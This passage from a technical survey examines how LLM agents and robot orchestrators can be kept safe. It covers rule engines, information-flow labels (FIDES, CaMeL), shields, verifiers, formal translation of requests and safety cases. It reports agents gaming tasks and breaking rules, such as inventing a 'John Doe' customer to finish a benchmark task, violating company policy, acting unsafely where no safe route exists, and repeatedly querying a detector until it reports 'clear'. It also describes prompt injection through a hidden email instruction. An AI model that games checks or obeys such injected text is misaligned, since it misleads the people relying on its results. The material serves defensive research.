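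In one experiment, the researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent wrote programs for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. In two categories, none of the agent's programs contained the requested fault. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the paper's claim of more than 90%. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs to be harmless and let them run.

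The rules were written by hand from descriptions of the same risks, so the experiment shows how well rules cover dangers their writers already know about. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the rest.

One of the hand-written rules shows the limits of this approach. It flags any program that contacts an address outside an approved list and also prints something, without checking whether the printed text came from that address. The researchers note that tracking data through the program would make the rule more accurate.

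A rule engine could prevent the office agent's leak with the rule "after reading a confidential record, never send anything to an outside address", which has the same form as the hygiene rule. But if the agent reads a record in the morning, the rule also stops it from sending an unrelated invitation to a supplier in the afternoon. AgentSpec checks only the next action, so unlike a shield it can let an agent reach a state where every action breaks a rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that monitoring agents while they run is the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

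### Tracking where data came from

A more precise approach is to block a message only if it contains confidential data. Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, does this by attaching labels to data and updating them as a program combines it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents in a system called FIDES. One label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and another records whether the data came from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces were. For example, if Ana and Ben may read a record and Ana, Ben and Cara may read an email, only Ana and Ben may read a summary of the two.

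Language models make this tracking difficult. In conventional software, it can follow a value from one place in memory to another, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may reword or summarise a text, or use it only to decide which tool to call next. The safe assumption is that everything a model writes depends on everything in its context. Under that assumption, an agent that has read one email from an unknown sender can't take any consequential action while the email remains in its context.

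CaMeL, a system from 2025, keeps untrusted data away from the model that makes the decisions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL as separating control flow (which calls the agent makes) from data flow (the values passed between calls). According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both use two language models. The first plans the task and makes the calls, while software stores untrusted results in variables whose contents that model doesn't see. The second, called the quarantined model, has no tools. It reads those contents and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or an email address.

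Suppose Ana asks the office agent to summarise a customer's record and send the summary to the address in the latest email about that customer. Ana and Ben may read the record.

| Step | Action | Who may read the result | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store the record in variable 1 | Ana, Ben | yes |
| 2 | Store the email in variable 2 | Ana, Ben, Cara | no |
| 3 | The quarantined model extracts an address from variable 2 into variable 3 | Ana, Ben, Cara | no |
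| 4 | The quarantined model summarises variable 1 into variable 4 | Ana, Ben | yes |
| 5 | Send variable 4 to the address in variable 3 | | |

A hidden instruction in the email, such as "forward all files to this address", can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the email. The attacker can still put their own address in the email, and step 3 will extract it. The labels deal with this through a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* calls "permitted flow", which lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. Step 5 can go ahead if the address belongs to Ben, but the system blocks it if the address belongs to anyone outside the list. The afternoon invitation to a supplier can also go out, because the agent didn't use the record to write it.

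Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to take over an agent. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. Without the rules, every design they tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so hiding data from the planning model isn't enough.

Hiding data from the planning model also rules out some tasks. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that the same sequence of calls can solve whatever the data contain from tasks in which the data determine the next call. Sending a summary to Ben is the first kind. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is the second, because the planning model can't choose its calls without information about the list. The quarantined model can help by answering a narrow question, such as "is anything due today?" A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker can change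 the answer but can't use it to pass on an instruction.

The guarantee depends on correct labels. If somebody gives the record the wrong list of readers, the system enforces the wrong list. Costa and colleagues describe the system's confidentiality guarantee as "explicit secrecy", which covers data that the agent copies or computes into a message but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. The model may also misunderstand a request even when all of its data are trustworthy.

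FIDES also assumes that the user's messages and the agent's configuration, including its tool descriptions, are trustworthy. This assumption is hard to defend for skills from a public registry, because their instructions are written for the planning model to follow. If an engineer labels a SKILL.md file trusted, a malicious author can influence which calls the agent makes, although the labels still limit where the data can go. If the engineer labels it untrusted, the planning model can't read the instructions and then take a consequential action, which makes most skills useless. The engineer could review the text before labeling it trusted, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the engineer predicted what the model would do with it.

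## Are tasks still completed when unsafe steps are blocked?

Any filter on an orchestrator's calls, whether a shield or a set of data labels, only removes choices. Every run possible with a shield was already possible without it, so if no safe run completes the task, the shield can't create one. If a safe run does complete the task, the orchestrator still has to find it, because finishing is a liveness property and a shield enforces only safety properties.

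Suppose the hospital robot must deliver medicine under the rule that its battery never runs out away from the dock. The table compares robots with battery capacities of four and five units.

| Call | Four-unit battery | Five-unit battery |
|---|---|---|
| Start | dock, 4 units | dock, 5 units |
| Go to the ward | ward, 3 | ward, 4 |
| Go to the pharmacy | pharmacy, 2 | pharmacy, 3 |
| Deliver medicine | shield blocks the call | delivered, 2 |
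| Go to the ward | ward, 1 | ward, 1 |
| Go to the dock | dock, 0 | dock, 0 |

The four-unit robot can recharge and repeat this trip every night without ever delivering anything. Without the shield, it would deliver the medicine and then run out of power on the ward. A better orchestrator would not help, because a delivery run uses five units. The five-unit robot can make one delivery per charge, but only if the orchestrator sends it straight to the pharmacy. If the robot collects waste on the way, it arrives with two units and the shield blocks the delivery.

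A shield can still raise the success rate in practice, because an orchestrator that meets a block chooses again and may choose better. Let s be the safe success rate without the shield, b the share of runs in which the shield blocks something, and r the share of those runs that still finish. If the shield interferes only with runs that would have broken a rule, then

safe success rate with the shield = s + r × b.

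Suppose that, without a shield, 60% of runs succeed safely, 25% succeed by breaking a rule, and 15% fail harmlessly. If r, the share of rule-breaking runs that succeed safely once the shield blocks the unsafe step, is 0.2, the shield raises safe successes from 60% to 65% of runs but lowers the share of tasks completed from 85% to 65%. A study could therefore report the shield as a gain or a loss, depending on whether it counts unsafe successes.

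### The "verifier tax"

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools that read and change a database. Its 50 airline tasks include changing a reservation, and its 115 retail tasks include returning an order. Company policy requires, for example, that the agent confirm the customer's identity before changing anything.

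The experiments used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three architectures. In the baseline, the model's calls ran immediately. In Triad, the model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a call. Triad-Safety added the policy rules to the verifier's prompt. Each combination of model and architecture ran three times on every task, for a total of 2,970 runs. The table shows the share of all tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely.

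| Model and domain | Baseline | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifiers intercepted up to 94% of the calls that broke the policy, but safe success stayed below 5% in almost every setting. After an intervention, the share of runs that succeeded ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. Runs with the verifiers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

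Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers can recognise violations but the models can't find a permitted alternative. Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as completed. Longer conversations didn't solve the problem. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B gained two percentage points when the limit rose from 15 to 30 turns, and higher limits brought no further gain.

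The data give little support to the idea that blocking itself lowers safe success. Safe success was almost zero in the baseline too, and adding a verifier did not lower it in any setting. Counting unsafe successes, runs with a verifier rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Runs with both succeeded only 7.7% of the time, but the rate was already down to 13.1% with tool errors alone. For GPT-OSS-20B, the near-zero recovery in retail is based on three safety rejections. The 94% figure, from the same model's retail runs, is also hard to reconcile with the violations in almost all of its successful retail runs.

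The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, and after three rejections in one turn the system let the last proposal through, so the verifier was not a shield in the sense used here. That happened in only 28 runs, so most violations got through because the verifier approved them.

Dantas and colleagues found no replication of these figures in their systematic review and gave the finding their lowest grade of certainty. They suggest that a refusal puts a model in a situation rare in its training, so its errors multiply, but no study they reviewed tests this. They also say that agents invent identifiers because a monitor has blocked the legitimate path, but the "John Doe" run had no verifier, so blocking can't have caused the invention there.

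### Stronger models and exact checks

Results on the same benchmark look much better when the check is a program instead of a prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which tests each proposed call against formal rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". If a call breaks a rule, the model has to produce another. The table gives the share of runs that broke a rule without Agent-C, and the safe success rate without and with it. The last column is r, which we calculated from the formula above.

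| Model and domain | Runs that broke a rule | Safe success without | Safe success with | Implied recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.1% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 32% |
| GPT-5, airline | 28.7% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 62.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 64.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 29% |

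No run with Agent-C broke a rule, which the method ensures by construction. The implied recovery rates are rough, since a 1.5-point gain on 50 airline tasks amounts to less than one task, but they suggest that recovery depends heavily on the domain as well as the model. All three models recovered less often on airline tasks than on retail tasks, whereas Sah and colleagues report the opposite.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found that a check that blocks unsafe steps slightly reduced task completion. They wrote their rules in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, and proved that the checking program agrees with the rules' logical meaning. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters completed 72.7% of tasks without the check and 68.9% with it. Without the check, the agents made forbidden changes to the database in at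 least 28 of 1,390 runs, or about 2%. The 3.8-point drop therefore suggests that the check also made some runs fail that would have done no harm.

Blocking reduced task completion far more on a second benchmark, DTap, which tests agents under attack. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change anything. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Like the robot with the four-unit battery, most of those agents had no way to do the work within their rules. Success on ordinary telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, stayed at about 75%.

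### Feedback after a blocked step

In the τ²-bench experiment, agents at first learned from a refusal only that their call had not run, and they often repeated it. When the refusal also included the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, and task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which was no longer significantly below the unguarded rate. The effect varied by model, and the largest model did worse with feedback than without it. Even an ideal agent would not complete every refused action, because some, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should never happen.

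A program can sometimes correct a refused call. Sankar and colleagues replayed the refusals afterwards and searched for a small change that would make each call comply with the rules, such as paying for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The search repaired 88 of the 252 calls that were refused because of their arguments, each with a proof that the rules allowed the new call. The search typically took two milliseconds. The agents never received these repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed with them.

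Detailed feedback mattered more in Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*. A language model planned missions for simulated trucks, drones and robot arms, and a separate program tried to compute motions that carried out the plan within the constraints. When it failed, the model received the violated constraint and the tasks involved. In one example, two trucks had to cross a yard within 20 seconds while staying at least a metre apart:

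1. The first routes met in the middle at the same moment, and the program reported the collision.
2. The model sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which takes 37 seconds at the truck's speed of one metre per second.
3. After a second report, the model found two routes of 20 metres that used the shared stretch of road at different times.

With GPT-5, this method completed 87.9% of missions, compared with 63.6% when the model was told only that an error had occurred and 54.3% without replanning. The three approaches ranked the same way with the two other models tested. However, some repairs avoided the error by dropping part of the request. A model told about a collision might send the trucks one after the other, although the user had asked for them to move in parallel. The motion program accepted such plans, and Dai and colleagues counted them as failures only because they compared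 the results with the original request.

Robots can also recover when a check stops them during a run. With the safety chip's explanations, the robot Spot finished almost all of its tasks, but every task in those tests could be finished in a permitted way.

### Keeping the goal within reach

Feedback helps only if the goal can still be reached, which a nonblocking supervisor guarantees. The algorithm for computing such a supervisor deletes states in which every skill might break a rule, as the algorithm for a shield does, and adds a step that deletes states from which no sequence of allowed skills leads to the goal. It repeats both steps until there are no more states to delete.

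For the four-unit robot, the extra step deletes the dock at every level of charge, because no allowed route from there includes a delivery. No nonblocking supervisor therefore exists for a robot that starts at the dock, and the hospital learns before the first night that the robot needs a bigger battery. For the five-unit robot, the extra step deletes nothing, because the robot can always return to the dock, charge and try again.

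Agent-C includes a weaker form of this test. It admits a call only if some later sequence of calls would satisfy all the rules. Suppose one rule requires a receipt after every refund and another forbids receipts above $500. Agent-C would refuse a $600 refund, instead of making it and then being unable to issue the receipt. But the test checks only the rules, so a call can pass it and still make the customer's request impossible to complete.

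Nonblocking supervision ensures that the orchestrator can always still complete the task, but not that it will. If the orchestrator chose every allowed skill with probability at least ε > 0 at each step, it would eventually deliver the medicine with probability 1. The five-unit robot needs at most six calls to make a delivery from any state, so it would deliver within any six calls with probability at least ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees only that delivery takes at most six million calls on average. Nobody has established such a minimum probability for a language model, which may repeat the same choice indefinitely.

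A deadline gives a stronger guarantee because it turns delivery into a safety property that a shield can enforce. Suppose the robot must deliver within ten calls, and the shield allows a call only if enough calls remain afterwards to complete the delivery. The table shows what happens if the orchestrator always tries to shuttle between the dock and the ward.

| Call | Skill that runs | State afterwards | Calls left | Calls needed to deliver |
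|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the ward | ward, 4 units | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | go to the dock | dock, 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | go to the ward | ward, 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | go to the dock | dock, 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | charge | dock, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | go to the ward | ward, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | go to the pharmacy | pharmacy, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | deliver medicine | pharmacy, 2 | 2 | 0 |

At call 7 the shield blocks the return to the dock, because going back would leave only three calls for a job that needs four. At call 8 it blocks the return to the ward, so delivery is the only option. This works only if the result of each skill is certain, since a closed corridor could use up the spare calls. Software must also be able to make the last permitted call itself, in case the language model stops proposing anything. The shield must now be given the goal as well as the rules, so it does part of the orchestrator's job.

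### Fallbacks and asking a person

Unguarded models act unsafely most often when a task has no safe route. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of risky decisions by agents, frontier models acted unsafely in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases where the request could not be fulfilled safely, compared with 5.4% to 7.4% of cases where it could. A shield prevents the unsafe act, but the agent then needs another action to take.

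If the hospital robot has a skill for reporting a problem to staff from anywhere, engineers can change its goal to "medicine delivered or staff informed". Even the four-unit robot can achieve that, so a nonblocking supervisor exists again. Because reporting is always available, a counter can also enforce the rule "within ten calls, either deliver or report" without an estimate of how long a delivery takes. The proof then depends on the reporting skill working even when the robot is lost or its network is down, and reporting helps only if someone responds.

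The decision to ask shouldn't rest with the language model alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, and on 38.8% of the deliberately ambiguous ones, the models failed to clarify the request before acting. Sankar and colleagues instead make confirmation a condition that software checks. A customer's approval can be used only once, for one exact action with the same arguments and account state, so approval for one refund can't authorise a larger one. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of approval. In the experiments, a language model did this and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly.

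A handover can also be the right result. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer demanded a refund for a ticket he said he had booked ten hours earlier, but the database showed an older booking date. The verifier rejected the refund, and the agent explained the policy and, when the customer insisted, transferred him to a human. The benchmark scored the run as a complete success.

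## Do the formal rules and symbols mean what the user meant?

In that airline run, the verifier could reject the refund because the company had written down its refund policy and the database held the true booking date. Plan checkers, shields and rule engines all need a specification that expresses what people want and symbols that match the facts. Language models often supply one or both. For example, GPT-4 wrote VeriPlan's formal rules, and another language model wrote RoboGuard's.

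Quartey organises what can go wrong around three questions, which he calls the interfaces of intent, action and world.

| Interface | Question | How the hospital robot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did the robot understand the request? | A nurse asks for waste collection after the delivery, and the robot treats the order as optional |
| Action | Did the skill have its intended effect? | The robot runs "deliver medicine", but the box sticks in its gripper |
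| World | Does the robot's internal map still match reality? | The map shows a free corridor where staff have parked a bed |

A proof that a plan keeps its rules assumes that the answer to all three questions is yes.

### Translating a request into a formal language

If a translation is ungrammatical, the checker rejects it and the system can ask for another. But no checker can tell from the formula alone whether a grammatical translation means what the user meant. For example, if a nurse wants the robot to stay out of the pharmacy until it has visited the ward, F (at ward ∧ F at pharmacy) is grammatical but wrong, because it lets the robot visit the pharmacy first.

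In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error. They gave language models English descriptions of planning tasks and asked for the matching PDDL problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Comparing the text of two files isn't enough to tell whether they match, because differently written files can describe the same problem. With only three blocks, for instance, the goal "block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3" implies that block 3 is on the table, so a file may state that fact or leave it out. Zuo and colleagues' program therefore adds every fact the goal implies, turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. They proved that this test is correct under their definition of equivalent problems.

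When GPT-4o was given no examples, 96.1% of the files it wrote could be parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About 70% described a solvable problem that was not the one posed. A search program would find a valid plan for each of these, and even a validator with a machine-checked proof would accept it. Dantas and colleagues, who cite a range of 24.8% to 34.2% on one benchmark, conclude that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe.

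The low figure comes from a 2024 model given no examples, and Ramani and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest that newer models translate short planning puzzles far better. Grammar is also easier to fix than meaning. In *LTLCodeGen* (2025), a language model writes code that produces the formula. This reliably makes the formula grammatical, but the formula can still express the wrong rule.

Translation accuracy for temporal logic depends heavily on the commands. Wu and colleagues retrained Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, and compared it with the one they built for SELP. The table shows the share of commands that each translated correctly.

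| Translator | OSM | Cleanup World | DroneNav | TabletopManip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL | 94.0% | 88.0% | 10.8% | not tested |
| SELP, without voting | 92.7% | 91.0% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| SELP, with voting | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 95.2% |

Crowd workers wrote the commands in OSM and Cleanup World, and most are simple. DroneNav and TabletopManip have much larger formulas, which combine a long list of tasks with up to five rules, and Lang2LTL almost always failed on DroneNav. SELP scored 98.0%, but Wu and colleagues generated the test commands in nearly the same way as the training data. For both, a program wrote random formulas and turned them into stilted English, which a language model then reworded. Real users, such as a hurried nurse, may phrase commands quite differently.

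### A vote among formulas

In SELP, a language model first explains and rewords the command in 20 ways. The translator then writes ten formulas for each version, 200 in all. A program groups the formulas by meaning and picks one from the largest group. SELP's constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden steps as the planner writes them, enforces whichever formula the program picks.

Sorting by meaning matters because one rule can have many spellings. Suppose A stands for collecting waste and B for entering the pharmacy, and the translator writes five formulas for the hygiene rule:

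- G(A → G ¬B), twice
- ¬F(A ∧ F B), once
- G(A → X ¬B), twice

G(A → G ¬B) and ¬F(A ∧ F B) are equivalent, since both forbid visiting the pharmacy at any time once the robot has collected waste. G(A → X ¬B) forbids it only at the next step. The vote is tied if we count identical formulas, but the correct rule wins three to two if we group formulas by meaning.

Now suppose that each formula is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of five are right is

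10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Five votes therefore cut the error rate from 30% to about 16%, and 200 votes would reduce it to almost nothing. But suppose instead that the model always reads 70% of commands correctly and always misreads each of the other 30% in the same way. Then voting leaves the error rate at 30%, however many formulas the model writes.

Majority voting can give high confidence only if the model is right more than half of the time on the command in question. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy over 50% is enough, but a high average over many commands doesn't show that the model meets this condition on each one. On DroneNav, voting removed more than four fifths of the errors, but a vote among 200 independent formulas, each 88.4% likely to be right, would have removed practically all of them. For the 2% of commands still translated wrongly after voting,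 the model must have written some wrong formula more often than the right one. On the two datasets with commands from crowd workers, voting removed only about half of the errors. Some of the rest may be mistakes in the datasets, since Wu and colleagues mention noisy data as a common problem.

Rewording an instruction can't restore what the user left out. A nurse who says "don't go to the pharmacy after collecting waste" may mean "until somebody has cleaned you", but all 200 formulas could bar the robot from the pharmacy for the rest of the night.

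*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds a formula by having the model answer a series of questions, and estimates how certain the model is of each answer. When the model isn't certain enough, the system asks a second model and then, if necessary, the user. The user chooses the success rate in advance, and the method sets its confidence thresholds to achieve it using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates the thresholds on examples with known answers. Unlike a vote, this accounts for how often the model is confidently wrong, but guarantees of this kind hold on average over commands that resemble the calibration examples, not for each command.

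### Asking people to confirm the meaning

A person can also check the translation, as the experts did in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. The researchers rely on earlier evidence that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Their system translates each rule separately, so the expert reads one short formula at a time. Expert approval works well for rules that stay the same for months, but not for a new request during a night shift, when no expert in temporal logic is available.

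Quartey's system LIMP asks the user instead. A language model translates the instruction into temporal logic with three robot predicates (being near something, picking it up and releasing it) and a description of each object. A fixed program then turns the steps of the task back into English, and the user is asked whether those steps are right. If the user objects, the correction goes back to the language model, which writes a new formula. Because a fixed program writes the English, the text reflects the formula, whereas a language model might repeat what the user had asked for.

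The user can catch a missing step or a wrong object without knowing any logic. But users may approve a description that they interpret differently from the robot. In LIMP, "the whiteboard in front of the toy" means a whiteboard that is closer than the toy to the starting point of the robot's map, measured along one axis. Someone on the far side of the room may mean a different whiteboard, and will still approve the description because it matches their words. The steps also show only one way to satisfy the formula, and the formula may permit others that the user would reject.

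Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, using GPT-4 for the translation. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model writes the list of steps directly. The table shows the share of instructions for which each system's plan satisfied every requirement. The figures for LIMP come from its translations before any correction by a user.

| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan |
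|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% |
| Loosely worded requests | 25 | 76% | 96% |
| Simple "move this there" requests | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Complicated order of steps | 37 | 65% | 35% |
| Complicated order and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% |

LIMP did much better when the order of steps mattered or the robot had to avoid something. It did worse on open-ended requests, such as when a speaker mentions liking fruit and asks for "something I would like" on the yellow sofa. NLMap-SayCan could propose some fruit, but LIMP's translation step, which learns from a few examples, wasn't designed to guess at objects the user hadn't named. Translation into logic therefore helped with requirements the user stated but hindered LIMP when the user left the choice open.

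Neither the expert nor the user can tell from a formula whether the robot has attached the right object to each symbol. LIMP displays the objects it has found on a three-dimensional map, but the user can't correct them there. Quartey reports that the object detector is the main source of error in this part of the system.

### When a symbol is wrong

Suppose the hospital robot must enter a corridor only when it is clear, and the labelling function gets this wrong:

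1. A steel trolley stands in the corridor, but glare hides it from the robot's camera.
2. The object detector reports no obstacle, so the robot's software records none.
3. The planner treats every fact missing from its records as false. "Obstacle in the corridor" is therefore false, and the labelling function marks "the corridor is clear" as true.
4. The model checker proves that the plan keeps the rule, and the shield allows the call.
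5. The robot drives into the trolley. The trace shows a clear corridor at that step, so an audit of the trace finds no violation.

The only remaining protection is the driving skill, if its contract covers obstacles and its sensors are better than the camera. Quartey points out that treating missing facts as false is convenient for search, but that failing to detect an object isn't evidence that it is absent. An engineer can avoid this error by giving the symbol three values (clear, blocked and unknown) and letting the robot enter only if the camera has recently viewed the whole corridor. This would have helped if the camera had not viewed the corridor, but glare can still make a blocked corridor look empty.

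The orchestrator can make such errors more frequent. Suppose the detector misses an obstacle in 2% of looks, and something blocks the corridor 10% of the time. A single look then gives a false "clear" once in 500 cases. But a language model trying to finish a delivery may respond to "blocked" by looking again until the answer changes. If the misses are independent, 50 looks at a blocked corridor give at least one false "clear" with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The detector's accuracy per look hasn't changed, but the orchestrator chooses how many looks to take. A fixed rule that requires several clear readings in a row would prevent most of these errors, unless the same glare spoils every reading.

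### Effects that a skill doesn't declare

Symbolic planners assume that a skill changes only the facts listed in its description. Suppose "collect waste" reliably empties the bin but leaves it standing in the corridor. The skill's exit condition, "waste collected, one unit less charge", is true every time, so tests of the contract will all pass. But the planner still lists the corridor as clear, based on an earlier observation, because the skill's description doesn't remove that fact. Software skills have the same problem. A skill that reads a customer's email may also mark it as read, and a colleague who works through the unread messages will then miss it.

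A robot's actions can make its map out of date even when their effects are declared. In one of Quartey's examples, a robot takes a blue ball from under a garden table and leaves it beside a conifer. The next instruction is to put the ball on the table. If the robot still uses its original map, it will look for the ball under the table, even though it has understood the instruction correctly.

Quartey's system REALM updates the map after each planned action. It stores the garden as about six million small coloured 3D blobs. When the plan moves the ball, the system moves the ball's blobs, so it has to identify them correctly. An early method assigned 724 blobs to the ball, but 470 of them had centres outside the box around it, so moving the ball on the map would also have moved pieces of the table and the ground. A stricter method reduced the number to 254. The system then found the ball on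 the updated map within 2 centimetres of its predicted place and 3.7 metres from its starting point.

This result shows that the map stayed consistent with the plan. It doesn't show that the map matched a real garden, because Quartey simulated the robot's movements and used an image generator to make the pictures of the scene after each move. If a real robot had dropped the ball halfway, only new camera images could have revealed it.

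After every skill, a robot could compare what it observes with the facts it expected, including those the skill wasn't supposed to change. That comparison would find the bin in the corridor if the robot looks there and has a symbol for it. It wouldn't catch a mistake that the parts of the system share. If the robot takes the wrong book to be "the red book", the specification, the skill and the updated map all refer to that book, so they agree with one another.

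### Skills that predict their own effects

A planner also needs to check whether a skill has worked. Engineers usually write or train a separate detector for each symbol. Quartey's third system, PACTS, builds detection into the skill. One neural network takes the current camera image and generates a short series of movements and, for each step, a score between 0 and 1 for every symbol, such as "door open". A symbol counts as true if its score is above 0.5.

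The network generates movements and scores together because different movements can have different effects. If a robot can push a block past a door on either side, one route may knock the door shut. Two separate networks could choose that route but predict the effects of the other route.

Quartey tested PACTS in a simulation where a robot presses a button to open a barrier and then pushes two blocks into place. He compared it with two separate networks, one that produced only movements and one that predicted only symbols, using four combinations of training method and network design. PACTS predicted the symbols more accurately in all four, with an F1 of at least 0.98, against 0.83 to 0.95 for the symbol network. In the best combination, PACTS also earned the maximum reward in every run, while the movement network averaged 0.83.

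The results were mixed on two more realistic kitchen and coffee-making tasks. In two of the four combinations, PACTS predicted the symbols less accurately and earned less reward than the separate network (0.93 against 0.97, and 0.91 against 0.99). All the reward figures come from only seven runs per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), the paper that introduced PACTS, shows how a planner can use the scores. While the robot was aligning a block, the researchers closed the door it had just opened. The scores changed with the new images, and the planner detected that its plan no longer applied. It then had the robot reopen the door and finish the alignment, a sequence the robot had not been trained on. This was a single illustrative run, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries succeed.

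The scores are still predictions. At each step, the system predicts the next state, makes one movement, and gives the planner the prediction it made before moving. A new image corrects the scores at the next step, if there is one. If the scores predict that a cube will be in the box after the last movement, the task ends, even if the cube slipped as the gripper opened. A camera or scale that checks the box afterwards would provide independent evidence. Quartey also notes that a score of 0.9 need not mean that the symbol is true nine times out of ten, so an engineer should test how reliable the scores are. The engineer should also require more certainty for "the corridor is clear" than for "the cube is in the box".

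PACTS can report only on the symbols it is given. In these experiments, people chose the symbols and described each skill's conditions and effects by hand, and the simulator supplied the correct values for training. If the list has no symbol for a bin in the corridor, the skill can't report that it left one there.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Better translation and sensors improve only the rules and symbols that a system already has. If nobody wrote a rule, there is no formula or automaton for a checker or shield to enforce. Of the hospital robot's possible sequences of ten calls, 2,617 keep the hygiene rule, and a checker with only that rule treats them all as equally good. In some, the robot makes its delivery promptly. In others, it delivers only on the last call or makes several noisy waste collections on a ward full of sleeping patients.

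The hospital can add a rule about noise at night once someone thinks of it, but only if the robot has a symbol for the time of day or for a sleeping patient. Quartey observes that a fact can matter to a task even if the instruction doesn't mention it, for example that the shelf where the robot is to put a book is unstable. He suggests testing robots on tasks from which designers have deliberately left out something important, to see whether they recognise that their description of the world is inadequate.

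Engineers can also list what the robot may do instead of what it may not. An omission then stops the robot from doing something useful, which people notice and can correct, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed until the robot does harm. But a list of approved plans limits the robot to tasks that someone has foreseen, and a list of approved skills does not restrict their order or timing.

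A language model can propose missing rules, as RoboGuard's does, but only for dangers it recognises, and the models Zhang and colleagues tested often overlooked dangers that nobody had mentioned. Where no rule applies, the orchestrator alone decides which of the permitted plans the robot carries out, including whether to leave a knife on the table or put it in the drawer.

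## What safety case could be made for a system whose orchestrator is unverified?

A hospital has to decide whether to let its robot onto the ward even though a language model makes every choice the rules leave open. Engineers usually justify such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The writer states a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each one, such as a proof, a test report or an inspection record. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately.

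The hospital could claim either that the language model chooses safely, which requires evidence about the model, or that the robot stays within its limits whatever the model chooses, which requires evidence about the rest of the system. Control engineers have used the second kind of argument for decades.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His Simplex architecture gives a machine a complex controller that nobody can verify and a simple one that performs less well. Engineers can prove that the simple controller keeps the machine within its limits from any state in a set called the recovery region. A monitor lets the complex controller run until its next action could take the machine out of that region, then switches to the simple one. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller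 and a simpler one that used the control laws of the older 747.

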